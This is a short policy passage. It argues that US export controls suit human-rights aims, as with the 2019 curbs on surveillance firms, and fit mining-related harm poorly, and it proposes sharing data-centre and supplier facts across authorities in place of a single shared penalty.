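Export controls have been used to protect human rights before. In October 2019, BIS restricted exports to Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision, over their part in the repression of Uyghurs. Refusing those sales addressed the abuse directly because the buyers were involved in it. Harm in mining is harder to address this way, since refusing to sell a chip does not help the person who mined its tantalum.

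The objection is therefore strong against using one penalty for both purposes. BIS should not refuse an export licence because a capacitor maker has poor records, and a labour inspector should not have to decide whether a customer threatens national security. The objection is much weaker against sharing basic facts, such as where a data centre is, who owns it and which factories supplied it. Each authority could use those facts under its own law, and the labour and environmental duties would remain in force if the chip rules changed again.
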